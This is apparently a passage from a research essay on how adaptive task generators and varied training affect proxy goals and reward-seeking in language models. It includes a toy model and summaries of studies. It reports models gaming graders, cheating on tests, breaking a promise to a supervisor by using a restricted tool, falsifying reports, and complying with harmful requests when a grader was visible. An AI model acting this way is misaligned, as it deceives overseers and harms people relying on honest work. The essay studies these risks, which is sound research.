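A direct test would train agents with an adaptive generator in mazes with a known proxy. At regular intervals, the experimenters would pause training and put the agent in test levels where the cheese and the corner are far apart. They would record where the agent goes and what share of the generator's current levels distinguish the two goals. This would show whether the agent starts pursuing the proxy before the generator stops producing such levels or only afterwards.

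Testing the effect of order would need a separate comparison. The experimenters could save the levels from one run and train new agents on them, some in the original order and others in a shuffled order. If the shuffled order produced fewer proxy goals, the original order would be part of the problem. The experimenters could also compare agents that replay a saved sequence with agents that each have their own live generator, to see whether responding to each agent's mistakes helps.

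The experimenters could also delay the first distinguishing levels by different amounts while keeping the total number of these levels fixed. If an early proxy is hard to remove, longer delays should leave more agents pursuing it at the end of training. Each delay would need many runs, since agents trained in the same way can learn different goals.

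## Varied environments and reward-seeking: a toy model

Most of the mice stopped going to the corner once doing so reduced their reward often enough. This suggests that generators should vary as many features as possible, so that no single feature reliably accompanies reward. That should work against a mouse that runs to the corner, but it may fail against an agent that works out what gets a high score and does it, because that strategy earns reward in every environment. According to one hypothesis, varied training even makes this strategy more common.

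The argument is mainly about language models, which now train on many kinds of automatically graded tasks. The mice had no information about how their reward was calculated, but a language model can reason about the program that will grade its answer.

### Local and general proxies

Suppose the cheese is equally often in each of the four corners. A mouse that always goes to the top left earns 0.25 on average, compared with 1 for a mouse that looks for cheese. If the cheese has also always been yellow and next to a dish, the generator can vary the colour and the dish too. Each feature that varies independently of reward makes one more proxy a poor way to earn reward, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

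Going to the corner is a local proxy, since it earns the reward only in levels with a particular feature. A general proxy earns it in every level that the generator can produce, so whether a proxy is general depends on the generator. "Go to anything yellow" is general if the simulator draws all cheese in yellow, but becomes local once the generator can change the colour.

Reward-seeking is much harder to confine to one kind of task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. On a new kind of task, such a model has to predict what the grader will reward, and if it predicts correctly, it scores as well as a model that simply wants to do the task.

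The true goal has so far meant whatever the reward function rewards, and by that definition this model makes no mistake while a grader is present. Problems arise when the grader rewards something the designers didn't want, or when there is no grader and the model has nothing to aim at.

There may be several general proxies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and adds that it is far from certain that any will arise.

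### How the toy model works

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from 2026, sets out a mathematical model of when reward-seeking would win. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about getting reward. In each environment, the expected reward is

R = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Here p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill, a, is the average reward of those attempts. The local skill, b, is the average reward of all other attempts, which rely on habits that suit the particular environment. If a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and p is 0.01, the expected reward is 0.402.

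Training changes all three quantities. The toy model represents each one by a hidden number that can take any value, and a sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Let z, x and y be the hidden numbers for p, a and b. Under gradient ascent on the expected reward, they change in environment i at these rates:

rate of zᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

rate of xᵢ = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ · pⱼ · aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)

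rate of yᵢ = Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ · (1 − pⱼ) · bⱼ(1 − bⱼ)

The first equation makes reward-seeking more common wherever it earns more than the alternative. The other two make each skill improve in proportion to how often the model uses it. C, D and E combine learning speed with transfer, how much practice in environment j affects environment i.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start out more skilful, for example because the instructions are vague and it helps to think about what the grader will check. Or it may start out no better but improve fast enough to overtake the local skill. In both cases it has to win before the local skill gets close to the maximum, because the advantage a − b then shrinks, and with it the pressure towards reward-seeking.

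More environments change the race if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between them. With N identical environments and a transfer of c between each pair, the speed of learning is multiplied by

1 + (N − 1)c

This equals 1 when c is 0, however many environments there are, and N when c is 1. Every environment can therefore strengthen the habit, while the model learns each local skill separately.

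### How many environments does it take?

A simplified case shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose reward-seeking already earns the maximum, so a stays at 1, and the local skill starts at 0.2. The habit transfers fully and local skills don't transfer at all. All basic learning speeds are 1. Dividing the growth of p by the growth of b gives

dp/db = N · p²(1 − p) / (b²(1 − b))

The table shows the share of reward-seeking attempts when the local skill reaches 0.99. These figures come from solving the equation with invented starting values.

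| Number of environments | Reward-seeking starts at 1% | Reward-seeking starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 13% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 81% |

A rare habit grows slowly because few attempts reinforce it. As it becomes more common, more attempts reinforce it and it grows faster. With 10 environments, the local skill nearly closes the gap before this happens, but with 11 it doesn't.

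*Physics of RL* calls the threshold the critical diversity. Here it is 11 environments if reward-seeking starts at 1% and 101 if it starts at 0.1%, so making the habit ten times rarer raises the threshold roughly tenfold. This agrees with the post's own simulations, where the threshold plotted against the starting frequency on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line. Some of those simulations used up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still rose with the number of environments, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

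### What the result depends on

Several assumptions carry the result:

1. Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.
2. The model can work out what the grader rewards, and pays no penalty for the extra reasoning.
3. Both kinds of attempt can eventually reach the maximum reward.
4. Getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't improve the other.
5. Transfers from different environments add up.
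6. The model trains on all the environments in parallel.

The post calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. Relaxing the fourth could strengthen the conclusion, because a reward-seeking model could probably use the local skills it had already learned. The post also reports the same general pattern when a sequence of increasingly hard environments replaces parallel training, but it gives no details.

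One reader objected in the comments that the toy model should account for the effort of learning each skill. If reasoning about reward still requires the right local skill in each environment, an agent has to learn both, and it would do better to learn only the local skill. But if one general skill could replace many local ones, it would take less effort to learn, and training should favour it even when it starts out very rare.

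Another comment pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The toy model counts everything except reward-seeking as "local", including arithmetic, careful reading and a general wish to do the task well. If these also transfer between environments, variety speeds up the learning of both reward-seeking and the "local" alternatives.

In the simplified case, reward-seeking must learn about 10.3 times as fast as the local skill to grow from 1% to half of all attempts by the time the local skill reaches 0.99. This takes 11 environments if local skills don't transfer between them, and 21 if they transfer at 5%. If they transfer at 10%, the ratio of the two speeds with N environments is N / (1 + 0.1(N − 1)), which stays below 10 however large N becomes, so reward-seeking never reaches half of all attempts in that time. Variety favours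 whatever transfers best, and the toy model can't determine whether that is reward-seeking or a general ability to do what the task asks.

The post proposes small experiments to settle such questions. Researchers would take a language model that benefits from reasoning about reward in known environments, fine-tune it to reason that way more often, and then train it on one environment or on many. If the theory is right, the runs with many environments should need a smaller initial increase in that reasoning.

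### Evidence on how traits spread

Later work supports the toy model's basic account of reinforcement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with GRPO, a method that has a language model answer the same prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. A behaviour that appears in a fraction f of the answers, with an average advantage A, gains weight in proportion to

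f · A

The toy model's first equation has the same form within a single environment. Reward-seeking attempts beat the overall average by (1 − p)(a − b), and multiplying by their frequency p gives p(1 − p)(a − b). The Beam researchers fitted one learning constant to a single run and used it to predict how much reward would rise in different parts of training. Their predictions of how behaviours evolved were more accurate when they used both frequency and advantage than when they used frequency alone.

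A trait can also spread when the reward doesn't target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes measured in language models trained with GRPO. Reasoning about the grader could spread this way if it tended to occur in high-scoring answers.

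When reward-seeking and the intended motive earn exactly the same reward, which one wins depends mainly on how often each occurs at the start. Geodesic, a research group, studied this with a toy model of a single task. If the intended motive produces 6% of attempts and reward-seeking produces 2%, with equal advantages, the intended motive gets three times the reinforcement. Its lead keeps growing under idealized training, but with small random samples, early luck can reverse the outcome. The reward curves don't show which motive is winning, because both earn the same reward.

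Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. These measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

In the toy model, variety can favour reward-seeking even if adding environments doesn't increase the total amount of training. If N environments each get 1/N of the training, a fully shared habit is still learned at speed 1 and each local skill at speed 1/N, so fixing the total doesn't change the habit's relative advantage.

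### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether real models seek reward, researchers have to separate two motives that usually produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wants:

1. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one feature and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
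2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate of showing the feature from the first copy's.

A large positive difference, called the grader gap, means the model follows the grader. The opposing authority matters because a model that had only read a lot about some coding style might start using it anyway. The prompt didn't state the preferences because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

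The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The average grader gap across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style tended to rise during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

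In the task with the clearest numbers, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

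The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The documents may have affected the absolute rates. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before the fine-tuning, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. This is a reason to rely more on the gap between the rates than on either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

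Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose motives they knew more about. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps favoured the authority each model had been trained to please. In another check, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points on one coding feature, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86 points.

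*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication on a different model and did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always increase reward-seeking by an amount this method can detect.

Neither study tests the claim about variety. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from one run, so the rise could come from more training on the same tasks. They expect continued reinforcement learning to make models more likely to track the grader, since this strategy scores well across many environments. A direct test would have to change the number of environments while keeping total training the same.

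There is also evidence that the habit can transfer widely among graded tasks without spreading beyond them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would comply with such requests when the prompt included a statement that the task was graded and a grader was clearly visible. In the toy model's terms, transfer between two graded tasks may be much stronger than transfer from a graded task to a conversation.

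### What a diversity-seeking generator would leave behind

None of these studies used a generator that adapts to the agent, so what follows is inference. If a generator that maximizes diversity, for instance with a novelty measure like POET's, varied the position, colour and surroundings of the cheese, it would remove the proxies based on those features. The true goal would remain, along with any general proxy the agent can learn. A small maze network with no information about a grader probably can't learn reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, but a language model that already knows how such training works may be able to.

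Switching from diversity to regret would not fix this, because the agent's return and the best achievable return both come from the same reward function. An agent that successfully maximizes that reward has zero regret in every level, including levels where the reward is wrong. No level is distinguishing for this agent, so a generator has none to find. PAIRED's second agent can't help, because the same reward function scores both agents. Learnability has the same problem, since an agent that always succeeds scores 0.

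Another of Geodesic's examples shows how selecting tasks by regret could encourage a model to cheat. The model can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, while a trick that fools the grader works on all of them. The honest strategy has an average regret of 0.2 and the trick has none. A regret-based generator would select the tasks that the honest model fails, where only the trick earns reward. Geodesic found that a model that initially used the trick rarely learned the honest strategy first, but switched to the trick after enough further training.

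A reward-seeker does have regret when it misjudges its grader. Suppose it expects the grader to check only the final answer, but in some tasks the grader also reads the working. The model loses reward on those tasks, so a regret-based generator would select more of them. The model might come to care about sound working, or it might just learn when the grader reads the working. Either change would bring the regret to 0. Researchers would need evidence other than the reward to tell the two apart, such as how the model behaves after they change its beliefs about the grader.

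## Language models that generate each other's training tasks

Language models can write training tasks as well as solve them, so researchers have rebuilt the generator-agent loop with language models in both roles. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists matching difficulty to the agent's ability as one of three main ways environments now evolve. According to the survey, researchers have established methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism.

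GenEnv and EvoEnv reject a task if the agent fails every attempt at it, while COvolve prefers such a task to any other. If the agent fails because it pursues a proxy goal, the selection rule determines whether it keeps training on tasks that could correct it. The experiments with these systems measured ability and did not test for proxy goals, so the points about proxies below are inferred from the selection rules.

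### GenEnv: tasks the agent solves half the time

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained an agent together with a simulator that writes its tasks. Both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. For each task, the simulator writes the instructions, describes the available tools and supplies a way to check the answer. The agent attempts a batch of n variations of a task and solves k of them, so its success rate is p̂ = k/n. The simulator's reward is

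exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

Here α is the target success rate, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.5, and β determines how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from that target. The simulator then trains on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, while GRPO trains the agent to solve them.

The target of one half comes from a calculation about the agent's training signal. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the agent's update is proportional to p(1 − p), up to constant factors. This is the learnability score, and since

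p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

GenEnv's reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability.

The agent improved on all five test sets. Its score on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 14.2% to 54.5%, and its average over all five rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. The difficulty target contributed to these gains. When the simulator kept writing new tasks but was never trained on the reward, the agent did worse, and Guo and colleagues put GenEnv's advantage at 12.3%. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at about 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while the answers the tasks required grew about 49% longer.

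### What a target of one half does to a useful task

Suppose GenEnv trained the mouse that always runs to the corner, and the simulator wrote a batch of mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse never finds the cheese, its success rate p̂ is 0. With β set to 10 for illustration, the simulator's reward is exp(−10 × 0.5²), or about 0.08. The simulator would get a reward of 1 for a batch of hard mazes with the cheese in the corner if the mouse solved half of them.

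In practice, the useful batch has even less influence, because GenEnv trains the simulator only on batches within 0.1 of the target. The simulator may still write mazes like those in the useful batch by chance, but it never learns to write more of them.

More attempts would not help, because GenEnv would then more reliably rank the distinguishing mazes low for a corner mouse. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two kinds of task in the wrong order falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows.

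There is one exception because GenEnv scores whole batches. If half the mazes in a batch have the cheese in the corner and half have it elsewhere, the corner mouse solves half of them and the simulator earns the full reward. A batch of hard corner mazes can earn the same reward, so the rule doesn't favor the mixed batch, but it would keep it.

Even then, the mouse might not learn from the mazes it fails. If it goes to the corner and fails on every attempt at a maze, no attempt scores above the group's average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the cheese by accident, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and GRPO can then reinforce the successful ones.

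### EvoEnv: one model writes the environments and solves them

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoEnv, in which a single model both generates training tasks and learns to solve them. The model writes small Python programs, each of which can produce any number of problems of one kind. A program creates a problem, computes a reference answer, puts the problem into words and scores the response. The model can write a correct checker for problems that it often gets wrong. For instance, a program can sort a list of numbers instantly, while the model has to sort it by reasoning in text.

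The model starts from ten example programs written by people. A new program has to pass several checks before the model trains on its problems:

1. The program has the required parts and runs without errors.
2. It gives the same problem whenever it starts from the same random seed, and different problems for different seeds.
3. Its scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones.
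4. The model reviews the code three times, and a single rejection is enough to exclude the program.
5. The model attempts up to eight fresh problems and must solve at least one but not all of them.
6. The program is not too similar to earlier ones.

On 79 programs that had passed the automatic checks, a single review caught only 34% of the bugs found by a stronger model, GPT-5.4, while three reviews caught 88% when any one rejection was enough to reject a program. The verdict only determines whether a program is admitted, so the model gets no reward for writing code that its own reviews approve.

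Once EvoEnv admits a program, the program's scoring code stays fixed. Some earlier self-training methods took the model's most common answer as the correct one. If seven out of ten attempts made the same mistake, such a method would reward the mistake and penalize the three correct answers, while fixed code would reward those three. This matters for proxy goals because a habit that most attempts share would otherwise become the standard for judging them.

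Fixed code can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that requiring a partial success rate also filters out buggy programs that the reviews miss. But it would not filter out a program with a mistake that the model sometimes makes too, because the model would earn some reward by repeating that mistake.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. R-Zero trains a model on questions the model has written, DAPO here trains it on a fixed set of mathematics problems, and RLVE trains it in environments that people wrote.

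| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| DAPO | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RLVE | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. During training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on its training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the programs became harder, while its accuracy on 50 environments it had not trained on rose from 72.4% to 80.4%.

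EvoEnv's rule is somewhat more favourable to the corner mouse than GenEnv's. Its target success rate is 30%, which Shi and colleagues chose because the model soon masters programs it already solves half the time. Programs whose mazes the mouse solves 10% and 50% of the time are equally far from this target, so they earn the same difficulty reward. But if the mouse solves none of a program's eight trial mazes, EvoEnv keeps that program out of training, though the model may still earn a novelty bonus for writing it.

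As with GenEnv's batches, a program that generates a mixture of mazes could meet the target success rate. This would happen if it put the cheese in the corner in 30% of its mazes and the mouse solved only those.

### COvolve: a contest between environments and policies

COvolve selects the environments in which its policies do worst. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had the language model GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies as Python code. They treat the process as a zero-sum game, in which the policies' side gains exactly what the environments' side loses. Each round has four steps:

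1. GPT-5.2 writes several variations of an existing policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve runs every policy in every environment so far and records the success rates.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate over all these environments.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several variations of the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

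If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, the third step chooses the probabilities pᵢ that maximize

minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

At the start of each attempt, COvolve draws one policy according to these probabilities. Keeping old policies in the mixture prevents forgetting, since a policy that does well in the newest environment may fail in an earlier one.

Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve in grid mazes with locked doors, a two-dimensional navigation game and a driving simulator. Over the growing collection of environments, the mixture generally held its performance better than the latest policy alone. Its advantage was smaller on unfamiliar tests. In three standard mazes, both succeeded in every attempt. In a town new to the driving policies, the mixture succeeded in 71% of attempts and the latest policy in 62%, averaged over only two runs. An equal mixture of all the policies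 succeeded in 13%, so the calculated probabilities mattered. Policies written directly for the hardest environment, without the intermediate ones, failed in every domain.

COvolve looks for environments that minimize the agent's return. This would normally favor impossible environments, but built-in checks reject any environment without a solution. Sygkounas and colleagues leave regret to future work, suggesting it as a more principled way to control difficulty and avoid unsolvable levels. But if some policy could succeed every time in each candidate environment, their rule already maximizes regret, because the best possible success rate is always 1 and the environment with the lowest success rate therefore has the highest regret. A solvable environment doesn't always meet this condition. For example, a driver who can't see what is coming may sometimes fail however good the policy is.

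The table below compares the three rules for a corner mouse, using illustrative values of β = 10 for GenEnv and a standard deviation of 0.2 for EvoEnv's difficulty reward.

| Kind of maze | Success rate | GenEnv reward | EvoEnv difficulty reward | COvolve's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0 | 0.08, ignored | 0.32, not admitted | First |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes found by accident | 0.1 | 0.20, ignored | 0.61 | Second |
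| Cheese in the corner, hard maze | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | Third |
| Cheese in the corner, easy maze | 1 | 0.08, ignored | Almost 0, not admitted | Last |

As with POET's pairs, choosing the right maze does not guarantee that the next policy learns the right goal. COvolve tests new policies only in the newest environment, so if the cheese there is always at the bottom right, a policy can succeed by always going to that corner. An equal mixture of this policy and one that always goes to the top left, where the cheese was in another environment, would succeed half the time in each of the two environments, although neither policy looks for cheese. The instructions for the maze experiments reduce this risk by requiring each environment to vary its layout between attempts.

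They also name the goal. GPT-5.2 reads that the policy has to reach the goal square, and the best maze policy it wrote searches the whole map for a route there. A mouse trained with reward, by contrast, has to infer its goal. Writing policies as code also helps the environment designer, which receives the code of the current policies. If one contained a line sending the mouse to the top left, the designer could read it and move the cheese.

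But the designer can only change what its instructions allow. In the driving experiments, the car always started at the same place and followed the same loop through one town. A policy that relied on a quirk of that route would keep its advantage throughout training, as the mouse that went to the corner did when ACCEL could not move the cheese.

### Accidental pairings in training tasks

The clearest evidence of a learned proxy in language-model agents comes from the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which irrelevant tags on factual questions led to needless web searches on mathematics problems. They tried three tags, and all of them had this effect. One named a made-up web index as the question's source, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and the third was an instruction about how to mark the final answer.

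Tags that suggested code had little effect on searches, even on the factual questions. The researchers also did the reverse, attaching the search-related tags to the mathematics problems, which caused almost no needless use of Python. The habit therefore seems to require both a tool that the agent has learned to use well and a tag that already suggests that tool.

The researchers also varied how consistently the answer-format tag accompanied factual questions.

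| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Increase in searches on harder mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The effect largely disappeared once 30% of the tagged questions were mathematics problems. A generator would have to break the pairing much more often than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The 30% threshold comes from one training run per setting and may not apply to other tags.

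The remedy that worked was to score each decision to use a tool. A second language model judged whether the use was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points if it was not. This reduced needless searches on the mathematics tests to 0.3% or less, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

A target success rate could not have done this, because it depends only on the final answers. In the case with the largest increase in searches, accuracy hardly changed, so p(1 − p), applied to the averages, is 0.13 for the untagged problems and 0.14 for the tagged ones. The generator would therefore score the two kinds of problem almost equally, even though the agent behaved completely differently on them.

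Yang and colleagues found that a language-model agent can learn an accidental pairing from its tasks. They used a fixed set of questions, so their results don't show whether an adaptive generator would create such pairings, break them up or leave them unchanged.

### When the generator shares the agent's habits

PAIRED's two agents may come to share a proxy because they train on the same levels with the same algorithm. With language models, the generator and the agent can share tendencies before joint training begins. GenEnv's simulator and agent start as the same model, EvoEnv uses one model for both roles, and GPT-5.2 writes both sides of COvolve. No experiment has tested how this affects the goals an agent learns.

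The results on tags suggest how this could happen. A tag did the most harm when it already suggested the tool. A generator built from the same model as the agent probably has the same associations, so it may tend to write "find a reference" in tasks that need a search and "run this" in tasks that need code. The agent would then see these phrases paired with these tools in nearly every task, and would be predisposed to learn the pairing. GenEnv's agent and the agent in the tag experiment both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

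EvoEnv provides some evidence that a generator's preferences can narrow the range of tasks. Only one of its ten starting programs was listed under number theory, but number theory appeared in 68.2% of the programs the model wrote, despite a bonus for novelty. This may partly reflect how easy such problems are to check by computer. When the range of topics is narrow, more features of the tasks always occur together, though this doesn't show that the model learned a proxy.

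A shared habit could also affect the checks, because EvoEnv's model reviews its own code and may overlook an assumption it made while writing it. The audit found that the reviewer was weak at spotting settings that affect a problem but never appear in its text. An agent can't take such settings into account, whatever its goal.

A model may be well placed to find its own weaknesses. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model redesign its own training environment between rounds. The model's task was to guide several characters across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round, it read a breakdown of its failures and chose the mix of map sizes, the number of holes and how often a character had to wait for another. On tests with three characters, it produced valid plans 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained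 with randomly chosen settings. The trained model was also better than the original at redesigning the environment.

A breakdown of failures is more informative than a success rate. If the breakdown showed that the mouse had reached the corner in every failed attempt, a language model could infer the habit and move the cheese, even with a success rate of 0. But Chen and colleagues let their model change only three kinds of setting, and people chose which failures to count. A proxy based on anything else would not appear in the breakdown, and the model could not remove it.

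*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) uses a language model to generate three-dimensional scenes and gives it two instructions that could conflict for a mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. One is to make scenes easier where the agent stalls, which might mean returning the cheese to the corner. The other is to include more of the features the agent has not mastered, which would mean moving the cheese away. An easy maze with the cheese just outside the corner would satisfy both. Adapting the scenes in this way raised the agent's success rate on navigation tasks by 18 points compared with training in fixed environments, but the result does not show which goals the agent learned.

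As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured a shortcut like the needless searches while a generator adapted the tasks. *Environment Duels* (2026) may have the closest design. It pairs models that write environments with models that solve them and compares the results across pairs. Researchers could adapt this design to test for shared habits by training copies of one agent with different generators, some built from the same model as the agent and others from an unrelated one. They would then add the suspected cues to tasks where the cues are irrelevant and record which tools the agents use. If agents trained with a generator built from their own model followed the cues more often, shared habits would be a likely cause. The researchers would also have to count how often each generator wrote the cues, since an unrelated model may have habits of its own.
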